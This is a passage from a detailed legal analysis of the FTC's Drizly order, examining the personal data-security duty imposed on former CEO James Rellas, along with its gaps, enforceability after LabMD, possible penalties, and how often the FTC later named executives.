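The FTC could have used the same device with Rellas. The Drizly order requires an annual certification, but any senior manager or officer of the company may sign it. Requiring Rellas's signature would have made him answer for Drizly's security without naming him. But the requirement would have lapsed when he left Drizly, so it would not have protected the customers of his next company, whom Khan and Bedoya wanted to protect.

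### Questions to answer before naming an executive

Before it names anyone, an enforcer should be able to answer these questions:

- What would an order against this person achieve that an order against the company, or a certification signed by its chief executive, would not?
- What do documents and sworn testimony show about what the person knew, did and failed to do?
- Did the person receive a specific warning, and did they have the power to act on it at the time?
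- If they delegated the work, did they choose someone qualified and provide enough money and authority?
- Is there a reason to expect the same failure at another company?
- Will the person have enough power in a future job to do what the order demands?
- Would the enforcer name the head of a much larger company on the same facts?

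## Writing a security duty that follows the executive to other companies

Once the FTC decided to name Rellas, it had to specify what he must do at companies it had not investigated and could not yet identify. Part VII of the FTC's *Decision and Order* sets out this duty in little more than a page. Most of its difficulties come from the opening sentence, which states who owes the duty, at which companies, and by when.

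### Whom the duty covers, and where

The duty lasts ten years from 9 January 2023, the day the FTC issued the order. Drizly's own obligations last twenty years, and that period can start again if the FTC sues over a violation. Rellas's period cannot restart, so Part VII would still expire on 9 January 2033 even if he broke the order in 2032 and the FTC took him to court.

Part VII applies wherever Rellas is the majority owner, the chief executive, or another senior officer with direct or indirect responsibility for information security. Any one of these roles is enough, so he would owe the duty as a hired chief executive with no shares or as a majority owner who never works at the business. Because the order covers anyone who "functions as" a chief executive, Rellas could not avoid it by choosing a different title. "Indirect" responsibility would include a chief operating officer whose subordinate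 runs security. The order does not define the term, so it is less clear whether it covers a finance chief who sets the security budget.

Part VII leaves out people who control a company without owning most of it or holding one of these posts. The same order's duties to hand out copies and keep records use the broader phrase "majority owner or controls, directly or indirectly", and the FTC's order against Rawlins of InfoTrax also extends to businesses he controls. If Rellas held 30% of a company's shares but most of its votes, and chaired the board while others managed the business, he would probably owe nothing under Part VII, unless a court took "majority owner" to refer to votes.

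The business must also be a Relevant Business, meaning one outside the Drizly group that collects, uses, discloses or stores Covered Information from 25,000 or more consumers. Covered Information is any information from or about an individual consumer, and a name or an email address is enough. The threshold is one hundredth of the number of people in the Drizly breach, and a medium-sized online shop or a popular newsletter would meet it.

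The order does not make clear whether a business must hold 25,000 people's information at one time to meet the threshold or can reach that number over several years. The FTC also defined Covered Information as information "from or about" consumers but based the threshold on information "from" them. A data broker that bought all its records from other companies could argue that it had no information from consumers. The FTC could reply that the definition includes businesses that merely use or store information, and it would probably win, but more careful wording would have prevented the argument.

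### What Rellas must ensure

At each such business, Rellas must "ensure" that an information security program exists and that the business maintains it. He may delegate the work, but he must achieve the result, and the order makes no allowance for trying hard and failing. The duty binds only him, since the business has not signed the order. Once he leaves, Part VII no longer requires anyone to keep the program going.

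The order sets nine minimum requirements for the program, lettered A to I. The business must put the program in writing (A) and give it to the board at least once a year, with any evaluations and updates (B). If there is no board, a senior officer responsible for the program receives it. The business must also designate one or more qualified employees to run the program (C). The FTC's complaint faulted Rellas for not hiring a senior executive responsible for security, but an experienced engineer well below that rank would satisfy item C. Rellas could therefore comply with item C at his next company using an arrangement that the FTC criticised at Drizly.

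At least once a year, the business must assess and document the risks to Covered Information from inside and outside (D). It must then design safeguards against those risks, taking into account how much information is exposed, how sensitive it is and how likely the harm is (E), and check every year whether they are sufficient (F). The whole program therefore depends on the quality of the risk assessment, because item E does not clearly require the business to address a danger it overlooked under item D.

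Item G requires two kinds of test. The business must run a vulnerability test on its network and applications every four months, in which staff or contractors look for known weaknesses, such as outdated software, usually with automated tools. It must also arrange a penetration test every year, in which skilled people try to break in as an attacker would. The FTC had alleged that Drizly did neither regularly. Item G does not require outside testers, so the business may use its own employees.

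These tests might not have prevented the Drizly breach. An automated scan of the company's network would probably have missed a forgotten GitHub account with a reused password, because GitHub is a separate service. A penetration tester might have found the AWS credentials stored beside the source code, but only if the company had included its repositories in the test.

Item H requires the business to choose service providers, such as cloud hosts, that can protect the information, and to bind them by contract to do so. Item I requires it to evaluate and adjust the program at least once a year and whenever circumstances change, including any circumstances that Rellas himself knows, or has reason to know, may affect the program. Such a rule would have obliged him to make sure that Drizly reviewed how it stored credentials after its AWS keys were exposed in 2018.

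### What does not follow him

The law firm Alston & Bird (2022) described requirements for security programs, outside assessments and incident reports as standard in FTC security orders. Only the security program requirement follows Rellas to his next company. The table compares Part VII with the duties of Drizly and the businesses it controls.

| | Drizly and businesses it controls | Other businesses that Rellas owns or leads |
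|---|---|---|
| Time to set up the program | 60 days from the order's effective date | 180 days, with no stated starting point |
| Length of the duty | 20 years, or longer after a lawsuit | Until 9 January 2033, and only while he has a covered role |
| Specific safeguards (Part IV) | Twelve | None |
| Vulnerability tests | Every four months, and within 30 days of a reportable breach | Every four months |
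| Penetration tests | Every year, and within 30 days of a reportable breach | Every year |
| Outside assessment (Part V) | After the first 180 days, then every two years | None |
| Annual certification (Part VIII) | Yes | None |
| Breach reports to the FTC (Part IX) | Within ten days of notifying another government body | None |

Part VII's most important omission is that it names none of the measures that, according to the FTC, would probably have prevented the breach. Part IV covers each of them by requiring Drizly to audit account permissions, require phishing-resistant authentication from staff who can reach customer data, and use technical measures to keep unsecured keys off its network and cloud services. A competent risk assessment would lead most businesses to adopt these measures anyway, and after 2020 Rellas could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. But if his next company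 decided that it did not need one of them, the FTC would have to show that the decision was wrong, whereas at Drizly it would only have to show that the measure was missing.

The FTC had some reason to be less specific. In 2023 it could not know whether Rellas would next run a pharmacy or a dating app, which may need different safeguards. Security methods also change, and in a statement that the FTC printed with its analysis, Wilson questioned whether a data security order could stay relevant for twenty years. Still, the FTC could have put a few basic measures into Part VII. Almost any business with records on 25,000 people should require a second login check from its staff and keep passwords out of its source code. Part IV already allows for change by letting the FTC approve other authentication methods in writing if they are at least as secure.

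The rules after a breach are also much weaker for a new company under Rellas than for Drizly. If Drizly suffers a breach that it must report to another government body, it has to tell the FTC and, within 30 days, reassess its risks, repeat its tests and update its board. Part VII has no equivalent. It does not require Rellas to tell the FTC about a breach at the new company. Item I would require him to make sure that the company re-evaluated its program, but it sets no deadline for doing so after a breach.

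The annual certification also covers only Drizly. The order requires Rellas to sign it for as long as he is Drizly's chief executive, and lets another manager or officer sign only after that. The FTC's analysis omits this condition and mentions only "a senior corporate manager or corporate officer". Rellas must base the certification on his own knowledge or on experts he reasonably trusts. The FTC had used much the same device with Zuckerberg, but it also named Rellas in the order.

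### An example with dates

Suppose Rellas becomes chief executive of an online retailer on 1 March 2027. The retailer stores the names and email addresses of its 30,000 customers. He has 180 days to ensure that it has a security program, but the order does not specify which event starts the 180 days.

The only event that Part VII mentions is the issuance of the order. Counted from then, the 180 days ended on 8 July 2023, and Rellas would need a complete program on his first morning at the retailer. The FTC can hardly have intended this, because an incoming chief executive has no power over the company before he arrives. The FTC's analysis does not help, since it leaves out the 180 days altogether. The most sensible reading is that they start when he takes up the post. If the retailer runs its first tests on the last permitted day and then waits as long as the order allows between tests, the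 duties fall as follows:

- **15 March 2027:** Rellas must have told the FTC about his new role, under a separate part of the order.
- **28 August 2027:** The retailer must have its written program, a qualified employee in charge, a risk assessment, safeguards and suitable contracts with its service providers.
- **28 December 2027:** The second vulnerability test is due, and another follows every four months.
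- **28 August 2028:** The second penetration test is due, along with the yearly report to the board, risk assessment and review of the program.
- **9 January 2033:** Part VII ends. By then the retailer has run seventeen vulnerability tests and six penetration tests.

The duty to tell the FTC about new jobs continues after that, until the whole order expires in January 2043 or later. If Rellas resigned from the retailer in June 2029, his duty there would end at once. The retailer could then cancel the next test without breaking the order, though Section 5 would still require it to have reasonable security. Rellas would presumably have another 180 days to set up a program at his next company. A job that he took after 13 July 2032 would carry no duty to have a program in place, because Part VII would expire before the 180 days ended.

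The order counts consumers whose information the business holds, whether or not they buy anything. If the retailer had only 24,000 customers, another thousand newsletter subscribers would bring it to the Part VII threshold, and old records of former customers might too. Suppose it reaches 25,000 on 1 October 2028. The order doesn't make clear when the 180 days start. If they start on that date, Rellas has until 30 March 2029. If they started when he became chief executive, they ran out more than a year before the retailer became a Relevant Business.

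In another version, Rellas founds the company, keeps 40% of the shares and works as head of product, while someone else is chief executive. If he has no responsibility for security, Part VII does not apply, however many records the company holds. This is hard to justify if the other managers defer to him. The FTC could argue that he "functions as" chief executive, but it would need evidence of how the company makes decisions in practice. His position would also change if the engineers who handle security reported to him, since he would then be at least indirectly responsible for it.

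Finally, suppose that Rellas is chief executive and asks the board for money for the program, but the board refuses. The order makes no exception for this, as Wilson warned, so read literally, it puts him in violation from 29 August 2027. He could resign, which would end his duty but leave the customers no better protected. He may not even have given the board a copy of the order, because he has to do so only at businesses that he controls or mostly owns. A majority owner could usually replace a board that refused.

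### A reasonable relation to the violation

Part VII binds Rellas because he agreed to it. An executive who refused to settle could ask a court of appeals to strike out a similar clause. The main limit on the clause's scope comes from *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). The Supreme Court gave the FTC wide discretion over remedies but said that courts may interfere if a remedy has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices. The FTC may therefore forbid or require more than the exact conduct it has proved. Applying this test in *Telebrands v. FTC* (2006), the Fourth Circuit considered how serious and deliberate the violation was, how easily the violator could repeat it with other products, and whether the violator had broken the law before.

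The contents of Part VII would pass easily, because items A to I require the written standards, risk assessments and tests that the FTC said Drizly lacked. Poor security is also easy to repeat, since an executive can neglect it at any business that holds personal data. But Telebrands concerned one company's products, and Part VII applies to a person who moves between companies. The FTC would rely on the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in POM that Tupper might move to a similar company to justify extending the duty this way.

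An executive in Rellas's position would have better arguments on the remaining considerations. The FTC alleged a failure to act, and its only evidence that the failure was deliberate was the 2018 warning. The agency mentioned no earlier violation by Rellas. Tupper's order concerned health claims for a limited range of products, while Part VII covers every industry.

A recent decision suggests that some judges dislike such breadth. The FTC had barred Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, from advertising any product as free unless it met detailed conditions, and the ban was to last twenty years. In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, Jones (2026) called this order "remarkably broad" because it was not confined to tax software. She was writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court set the order aside for a different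 reason and did not decide whether it was too broad. Part VII is easier to defend because it lasts only ten years and applies only to the protection of consumer information. A court would probably find a reasonable relation, though it might shorten the term or raise the threshold if the executive had received no warning.

### LabMD and the problem of vagueness

The more serious threat to Part VII comes from a case about LabMD, a small medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Someone, probably the billing manager, had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC in 2009.

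LabMD fought the case for years. The FTC's administrative law judge dismissed the complaint because the agency had not proved substantial injury. The commissioners overruled him, and the FTC (2016) ordered LabMD to establish a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. By then LabMD had stopped operating, though it still held patients' data. It asked the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, to set the order aside.

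The Eleventh Circuit vacated the FTC's security order against LabMD in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018). Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but he objected to the remedy. The order required LabMD to rebuild its security to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" instead of requiring it to stop doing anything specific. He relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that held FTC orders must be clear and precise because the penalties for breaking them are severe.

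He explained the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC tells a court that LabMD's program is unreasonable because it lacks some measure, "x". LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable program does not need "x", and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. The judge cannot determine from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge ordered "x" anyway, the FTC could come back and ask for "y", then "z", until the court was helping to run the business.

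Tjoflat thought some security orders could be enforced. If the FTC had limited its complaint to LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, and a court could easily have enforced that order.

The FTC changed its orders in response. According to Mondaq's *FTC Summarizes a Year of Change in Its Data Security Orders*, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that the agency now wrote more specific requirements, tailored to the problems in each complaint. Drizly's twelve safeguards are an example. Part VII has more dates than the LabMD clause but, like it, leaves the choice of safeguards open. Its deadline is also less definite than LabMD's, which was the day the LabMD order became final.

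The FTC also dropped the words "reasonably designed" from Part VII, which requires a program that "protects" Covered Information. Read literally, this would put Rellas in violation after any successful attack. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because item E takes the likelihood of harm into account, which implies that some risk will remain. The court would then need another standard for how much protection is enough. The obvious candidate is reasonableness, which the Eleventh Circuit had found too vague to enforce.

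### Whether Part VII would survive

Rellas gave up his right to appeal, but if the FTC sued him for breaking Part VII, he could still argue that it is too vague. His consent would weaken that argument, since LabMD had fought its order. Still, Tjoflat reasoned that penalties under an imprecise order may be unconstitutional, because people must have fair notice of what could get them punished. Rellas would face the same kind of penalties. The LabMD decision does not bind courts outside the Eleventh Circuit, though, so a judge in Boston could reject its reasoning.

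Requirements with deadlines ought to be enforceable even under LabMD. Nobody would need an expert to see the violation if the retailer in the example went fourteen months without a penetration test, or had no written program, no report to the board or no one in charge of security. Tjoflat did call five listed components of LabMD's program "equally vague", so it would be risky to rely on the lettered items as a whole. But a requirement to test every four months is much clearer than one to design suitable safeguards.

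Item E would probably fail under the same approach. Suppose the retailer let its staff log in with a password and a code sent by text message, a method that Drizly may not use for access to customer data. The FTC could call this too weak, and Rellas could find an expert to call it adequate for a list of names and email addresses. The judge would then have to choose between experts, as Tjoflat described. The FTC could therefore enforce Part VII against an executive who did nothing, but would struggle against one who ran every test on time and chose poor safeguards.

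Rellas could also argue that he was unable to comply if his board had refused him the money. The FTC must show that a person was able to comply before a court holds them in contempt of an injunction, and Tjoflat treated the standards in a penalty case as essentially the same. It would be safer, though, to write such a defence into the order.

Precision may become more important if the FTC has to get such clauses from judges. In the Intuit case, Jones held that charges of deceptive advertising resemble the old common-law claim of fraud, so the FTC must take them to court instead of deciding them in-house. She did not consider data security. But Tjoflat had traced the FTC's theory in LabMD to the common law of negligence, and an executive could combine the two decisions to argue that a security case belongs in court too. If that argument succeeded, a judge would have to impose any personal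 duty through an injunction, and the federal rules require an injunction to describe the required acts "in reasonable detail".

The FTC could have removed most of these doubts with a few changes. The 180 days could run from the day Rellas takes a covered role or the day the business reaches 25,000 consumers, whichever is later. Part VII could list a few safeguards that suit almost any business, starting with the ones that would have stopped the Drizly breach. It could also excuse an executive who asked the board in writing for what the program needed, was refused, and promptly told the FTC.

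## Checking and enforcing the duty

Part VII applies at companies the FTC has never investigated, so the agency needs a way to find out what happens there. The closing parts of the order provide several, but nearly all depend on what Rellas chooses to tell the agency.

### What Rellas has to report

Rellas's fullest report was due on 9 January 2024, a year after the FTC issued the order. Under penalty of perjury, he had to list every business he worked for or partly owned, describe his role and authority at each, and state which were Relevant Businesses. He also had to explain in detail how he was complying with the order. He has to file another report like this only if the FTC asks for one.

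Otherwise the FTC relies on notices. Rellas must send a sworn notice within 14 days of any change in his title or role at a business, identifying the business and stating whether it is a Relevant Business. He must also notify the FTC within 14 days if he moves house or files for bankruptcy, or if a company he partly owns goes through a merger, sale or closure that may affect his duties.

The FTC learns from these notices where Rellas works, but not whether the company has a security program. In the earlier example, he would report his job at the online retailer more than five months before its program was due on 28 August 2027, and he would never have to report whether the program was finished. To find out, someone at the FTC would have to note the date and ask.

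Rellas might never have to report that a company has grown into a Relevant Business. If the retailer had 24,000 customers when he joined, he would correctly report that it was not a Relevant Business. When it later passed 25,000, neither his role nor the company's structure would have changed, so the order would not clearly require him to send a new notice.

The FTC can send Rellas a written request at any time, and he must answer under oath and produce records within 10 days. FTC staff may interview anyone affiliated with him who agrees to talk, and may pose as customers or suppliers. Undercover shopping would reveal little about whether a company had tested its network, so the written request is the more useful power. The FTC also keeps its general powers to demand documents and testimony, which it could use directly on the new company.

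Colleagues might report a failure too, but only if they know about the order. At any business that Rellas controls or mostly owns, he must give a copy to the directors, the officers and whoever is mainly responsible for data security, and collect signed receipts. He must also keep records there, including any that tend to show he broke the order. If he is a hired chief executive with few shares, he could argue that he does not control the business and that neither duty applies. The head of security might then never learn that a federal order requires the tests.

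### What outside assessments revealed at SpyFone

No outside assessor examines Rellas's later companies. An order against another chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, shows how much an assessor can matter. His company, Support King, sold SpyFone apps, which let a buyer secretly monitor someone else's phone. According to the FTC, the apps collected photos, text messages and locations, and an intruder accessed data on about 2,200 people in 2018. Zuckerman then told customers that the company had hired security firms and would work with the police, but it did neither.

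He settled in December 2021. The order banned him from selling monitoring products and required a security program at any business he controlled that collected personal information online. Unlike Rellas, he also had to get an outside assessor to check each program every two years.

In March 2023, FTC staff wrote to tell Zuckerman that he was violating the order. His first assessor had accepted statements about the security program without examining the evidence, but had still found several deficiencies. Over the next year, Zuckerman improved the program under FTC supervision and hired a second assessor, who judged it adequate by February 2024, with two areas left to improve.

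The assessments were useful again in 2025, when Zuckerman asked the FTC to release him from the order. He swore that his current and planned ventures had no connection to data collection. The FTC replied that, according to the assessments, his businesses collected significant amounts of personal information. If Rellas made a similar statement about a new company, the FTC would have no assessment to check it against and would have to investigate for itself.

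Assessors cost money, and a hired chief executive would have to persuade the company to pay for one. But the FTC could have required a single assessment within a year of Rellas taking a covered role. That would have given the agency independent evidence at each new company without the expense of repeated assessments for ten years.

### What a violation could cost

Rellas paid nothing in the settlement, but violating the order could be expensive. Under the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2018), anyone who violates a final order owes a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. Inflation adjustments have since raised the limit to $53,088, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The limit did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data they needed,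 as the Federal Maritime Commission explained in *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

Counting each day of a violation separately stops a violator from treating the penalty as a one-off fee. A House committee gave this reason for recommending the same rule for merger orders, in a report quoted in *United States v. Papercraft Corporation* (W.D. Pa. 1975). The committee warned that without the rule, a company could pay a single $5,000 fine and keep an unlawful merger.

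The court in *FTC v. Consolidated Foods Corporation* distinguished violations that continue until someone acts to end them from illegal discounts, each of which is over once the sale is complete. A missing security program continues until the company sets one up, so a court would almost certainly count the violation by the day.

If Rellas's retailer finishes its program on 6 December 2027, 100 days late, and the limit is still $53,088 a day, a court could impose at most about $5.3 million for one continuing failure. The government might argue that failing to meet each of Part VII's nine requirements was a separate violation, which would raise the maximum to nearly $48 million. That argument would probably fail, because Part VII imposes a single duty to ensure a program and lists the nine requirements as the program's minimum contents.

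Courts can impose much less than the maximum penalty. Judge Boggs (2003), in *United States of America v. Alpine Industries, Inc*, upheld a penalty in a case against a maker of air cleaners and its chief executive, William Converse. A 1995 FTC order had required scientific evidence for claims about what the machines could do, and a jury found that the defendants had kept making dozens of claims without it. The trial judge could have counted thousands of separate misstatements, but he instead counted 1,490 days and charged $1,000 for each, a tenth of the $10,000 limit he applied. In setting the amount, he considered the defendants' conduct, their financial resources and the need to deter others from ignoring the FTC.

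The gap was far wider in the Third Circuit's *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*. The trial judge counted each of the 17,940,521 letters in a mass mailing as a violation and imposed a penalty of $1.75 million, less than ten cents a letter.

The Alpine case is the closer guide for Rellas because the judge counted days. It gives two possible figures, depending on whether a court applies the same share of the limit or the same dollar amount.

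| Basis | Amount per day | Total for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory ceiling | $53,088 | $5,308,800 |
| One tenth of the ceiling, as in Alpine | $5,308.80 | $530,880 |
| $1,000 a day, as in Alpine | $1,000 | $100,000 |

A court would probably set a penalty near or below the bottom of this range if Rellas had tried to meet the deadline and no data had leaked. Alpine made unsupported claims for about four years, while Rellas would only have finished the program late. The penalty could be well above $530,880 if an intruder had stolen customer records during the delay, or if Rellas had ignored warnings from the FTC. He would owe the penalty himself because the retailer is not a party to the order, but the order does not stop the retailer from paying it for him.

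Rellas might not have to pay anything. The FTC said Zuckerman had failed to comply with his order in three of the previous four years, but did not mention seeking a penalty. If staff treated Rellas the same way, they would first send him a letter and give him time to finish the program.

### Bringing and proving a case

The FTC cannot impose the penalty itself. The Attorney General sues in a federal district court, usually after the FTC has referred the case, and does not have to follow the agency's recommendation. In *United States v. J B Williams Company Inc*, the FTC recommended a suit for $500,000 in total against a company and its advertising agency, but five months later the government sued for $500,000 from each. If the Attorney General does not act within 45 days of hearing from the FTC, the agency may sue in its own name.

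The government must prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. For the late program, it would have to show that Rellas held a covered role, that the retailer had information from at least 25,000 consumers, and that the 180 days had passed without a complete program. The last would be the hardest to prove, because the order does not state when the 180 days begin.

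The government would not have to prove that the chief executive meant to break the order. The penalty provision for final orders has no knowledge requirement, unlike the next provision in the statute, which covers violations of FTC rules. The judge would still consider good faith when setting the amount of the penalty.

Proving that something does not exist, such as a risk assessment nobody wrote, can be difficult, but Judge Boggs's opinion would help the government. Alpine's order required the defendants to hand over their scientific evidence on request. He held that the government met its initial burden if it showed that this evidence was inadequate, and that the defendants then had to produce something better. By the same reasoning, the FTC could ask Rellas for the retailer's written program and test results. If he could not produce them within 10 days, a jury could reasonably conclude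 that they did not exist. This would not settle the disputes over weak safeguards that Judge Tjoflat described in LabMD.

Alpine also shows how long a contested case can take. The government sued in December 1997, the jury reached its verdict in November 1999 after a fourteen-day trial, and the appeal ended in September 2003. A case that long would take up more than half of the ten years for which the order binds Rellas. To protect customers in the meantime, the government could ask the judge for an injunction requiring a proper security program. If Rellas disobeyed it, he would be in contempt of court.

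### What happened at Drizly and to Rellas

On 18 January 2023, nine days after the FTC issued the final order, Drinks Intel's *Change of CEO at Drizly as COO moves up* (2023) reported that Cathy Lewenberg, Drizly's chief operating officer, had succeeded Rellas as chief executive. The timing does not show that the order caused the change, and the FTC had announced the proposed version nearly three months earlier.

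His departure made Part VII more important, since Khan and Bedoya had wanted the order to still apply to him if he moved to another company. It also meant someone else had to sign Drizly's first annual certification, due in January 2024.

The company's own obligations did not last much longer in practice. Uber announced Drizly's closure that same month and shut the service in March 2024. If Drizly met its deadlines, its first outside assessment was complete by about November 2023. The next would have covered the two years to September 2025. The order also binds Drizly's successors, so some duties might have passed to a company that took over its business and data. But the checks planned for twenty years had lost most of their purpose after the first assessment.

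A basic web search turns up no later business role for Rellas, though it could easily miss a private company or a part-time post, so it is unclear whether Part VII has ever applied to a business. No enforcement action against him under the order is widely known, but only a check of court records and FTC files could rule one out. Even that might miss a warning letter like the one Zuckerman received.

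### Asking the FTC for release

Rellas can ask the FTC to end the duty before 2033, because anyone under an FTC order can petition the agency to change it or set it aside. The petitioner must show that changes in the facts or the law require this, or that the public interest does, and must support the request with a sworn statement of specific facts. The FTC then invites public comment. If it reopens the order, it still has to decide whether to change it, and the burden of persuasion stays with the petitioner.

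Zuckerman tried this in June 2025. He argued that his order served no purpose now that SpyFone had closed, that his new businesses had nothing to do with spying on phones, and that the FTC's priorities had changed. He also complained that compliance cost him more than $100,000 a year. If the FTC would not cancel the order, he wanted it to exempt his new ventures from all reporting, audits and compliance requirements. According to Reed Smith's *Not So Settled After All*, he also claimed that the original case resulted from overly aggressive enforcement in response to a damaging media campaign.

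About 21 of the 27 public comments opposed him. Two of the six in favour came from close friends, and he wrote a third himself.

The FTC refused to release Zuckerman from the order on 5 December 2025. The decision took 161 days, longer than the 120 the statute allows, but the government shutdown fell within that period. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners then in office, made the decision. Neither had voted on the original order, so new leadership at the agency was not enough to release him.

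They held that a change of facts does not count if the parties could have foreseen it when they settled. SpyFone's closure was foreseeable because the order had banned Zuckerman from the business. They added that no change in the law conflicted with the order, and that the FTC still expected companies to protect personal data.

The commissioners pointed out that Zuckerman had not disclosed his businesses' revenue, so they couldn't tell whether the $100,000 cost was a heavy burden. They thought his own violations had probably added to his legal bills. They also saw a contradiction in his argument, because the order would cost his businesses little if they did not collect personal information, and customers needed the protection if they did.

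This last argument leaves out businesses in between, which hold a few hundred email addresses and might have to pay for a full program and an assessor. The commissioners could disregard such businesses in Zuckerman's case because his companies collected a lot of data. In Rellas's case, the threshold of 25,000 consumers already excludes most of them.

A petition from Rellas based on Drizly's closure would probably fail because the customers of his later companies need protection as much as they did before. He could hardly call his change of job unforeseeable, since the FTC wrote Part VII for that possibility. He could try to show that a particular job had made the duty unusually costly, but he would need the kind of financial details that Zuckerman left out.

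He would have a better chance if he asked the FTC for something narrower, such as clarifying when the 180 days start or adding an exception for an uncooperative board. He could not present such a board as a change of circumstances, because Wilson had warned about the problem before the order became final. He would have to argue that a clearer duty would serve the public interest by protecting consumers better.

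## Whether naming executives became normal practice and changes conduct

The Drizly order did not become a model for the FTC's later security cases. The agency announced or completed at least ten other data-security settlements between January 2023 and June 2026, and none of them binds an individual.

### The settlements after Drizly

In this count, Chegg, Ring and 1Health come from the FTC's list of press releases on data security. The FTC (2026) described the other seven in a report to Congress, two of them only in a footnote.

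| Company | Announced | Chair | The FTC's main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg, online education | October 2022 (final January 2023) | Khan | Careless security exposed data on millions of customers |
| Ring, home cameras | May 2023 | Khan | Employees spied on customers, and hackers took control of cameras |
| 1Health, genetic testing | June 2023 | Khan | The company failed to protect DNA data |
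| Global Tel*Link, prison communications | November 2023 | Khan | Unencrypted customer data lay open on the internet |
| Blackbaud, software for charities | February 2024 | Khan | An intruder went unnoticed for three months |
| Verkada, security cameras | August 2024 | Khan | A hacker reached more than 150,000 live cameras |
| Marriott, hotels | October 2024 | Khan | Three breaches exposed data on 344 million customers |
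| GoDaddy, web hosting | January 2025 | Khan | Several major breaches occurred between 2019 and 2022 |
| Illuminate Education, school software | December 2025 (final June 2026) | Ferguson | A hacker reached data on 10.1 million students |
| Illusory Systems, cryptocurrency transfers | December 2025 (proposed) | Ferguson | Hackers stole $186 million |

The count is incomplete. The FTC gave Congress only examples, and its list of press releases omits Marriott and GoDaddy and may omit other cases. For Chegg, Ring and 1Health, the count relies on headlines, which name only the companies. Headlines can omit charges against individuals, as the one about the telehealth company Cerebral did. The count also excludes cases mainly about selling or sharing data.

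Ten cases in a row without a named executive are enough to rule out naming as a routine practice. If the FTC named an executive in half of its security cases, the chance of such a run would be about one in a thousand. If it named one in a tenth of them, the chance would be about one in three. The figures are therefore consistent with the FTC either naming executives rarely or having stopped.

Khan was still chair when the FTC announced the first eight settlements, so a change of leadership cannot explain why naming did not spread. The FTC announced the Chegg case only a week after Drizly. In some cases it may have had a practical reason not to name the chief executive. For example, Arne Sorenson, who ran Marriott throughout the years of its breaches, died in 2021. But the FTC also did not name the chief executive of Verkada, a private company still led by one of its founders, much like Drizly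 before Uber bought it.

The FTC rarely explains why it left an executive out of a settlement, so we can only infer its reasons. Most of these companies were much larger than Drizly, and their chief executives were probably further from the details. An executive who faces ten years of personal duties also has more reason to refuse a settlement, and FTC staff may have preferred a quick agreement with the company. Whatever the reasons, the FTC under Khan left executives out more often than its statements on Drizly would suggest, which was closer to what Wilson wanted.

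The facts of the Illuminate case are the closest to Drizly's. A hacker used the login details of an employee who had left more than three years earlier, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The FTC alleged that a vendor had warned the company about numerous weaknesses almost two years before the breach. Drizly also had a forgotten account and nearly two years of warning. If those facts justified naming Rellas, they gave the FTC a reason to consider naming the head of Illuminate too. But the order defines the respondent as only the company and its successors. Both commissioners then in office approved it, on 5 June 2026 according to the National Law Review (2026).

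Ferguson's FTC did require Illuminate's chief information security officer (CISO) and Illusory's chief executive to certify every year whether their companies are complying. As with Zuckerberg's certifications at Facebook, the officer who signs is not a party to the order and no longer has the duty after changing jobs. Both orders last ten years instead of the usual twenty.

### Executives in fraud and privacy cases

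The FTC under Ferguson has been much more willing to hold executives liable when it accuses a company of cheating its customers. In 2026 it settled with three co-founders of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that went bankrupt in 2022. According to Mondaq, the FTC alleged that Celsius misappropriated more than $4 billion in customer deposits and advertised a $750 million insurance policy that did not exist.

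Alexander Mashinsky, the former chief executive, agreed to pay $10 million, Shlomi Daniel Leon $4.1 million and Hanoch Goldstein $2.4 million. The orders of 23 June and 17 July each also include a suspended $4.72 billion judgment against the individual, according to Orrick (2026). Mashinsky and Leon may never again sell products that let people deposit, exchange, invest or withdraw assets, and Goldstein may not sell retail cryptocurrency products. These bans apply for life at any company, whereas the Drizly order lets Rellas work anywhere and requires only that he look after security.

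Two other settlements followed within weeks. The bill-payment firm Doxo and two of its co-founders must pay $2.1 million over misleading advertisements and hidden fees (National Law Review, *FTC Secures $2.1 Million Settlement with Bill Payment Firm Doxo*, 2026). In September a fuel-card provider and its chief executive agreed to pay $100 million over unauthorised charges and exaggerated savings (National Law Review, *FTC Announces $100 Million Settlement Over Fuel Card Marketing and Fee Practices*).

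Ferguson inherited all three cases. The FTC had sued the fuel-card provider in 2019, Celsius in 2023 and Doxo in 2024. Finishing a case against an executive is weaker evidence of a policy than starting one, but his FTC has started some too. In September 2025 it sued both the chief executive and the company behind Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, alleging that they collected children's data without parental consent and sent users fabricated messages.

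The Cerebral case involved both privacy and security. In April 2024, under Khan, the FTC accused the company of passing sensitive information on nearly 3.2 million people to other firms for advertising and similar purposes. It also alleged security failures, such as letting former employees keep access to patients' records. The agency also charged the former chief executive, Kyle Robertson. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million, but Robertson did not join the settlement, and the FTC left a court to decide the charges against him. If the count included Cerebral, it would contain one case in which the FTC charged an individual partly over security. The count would also need to include any later order against Robertson.

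The FTC under both chairs thus named executives for what they sold or how they used people's data, and seldom for leaving data unprotected. Rellas remains the exception. The FTC under Ferguson says it is moving away from novel uses of Section 5, according to Mondaq, but it has kept bringing security cases.

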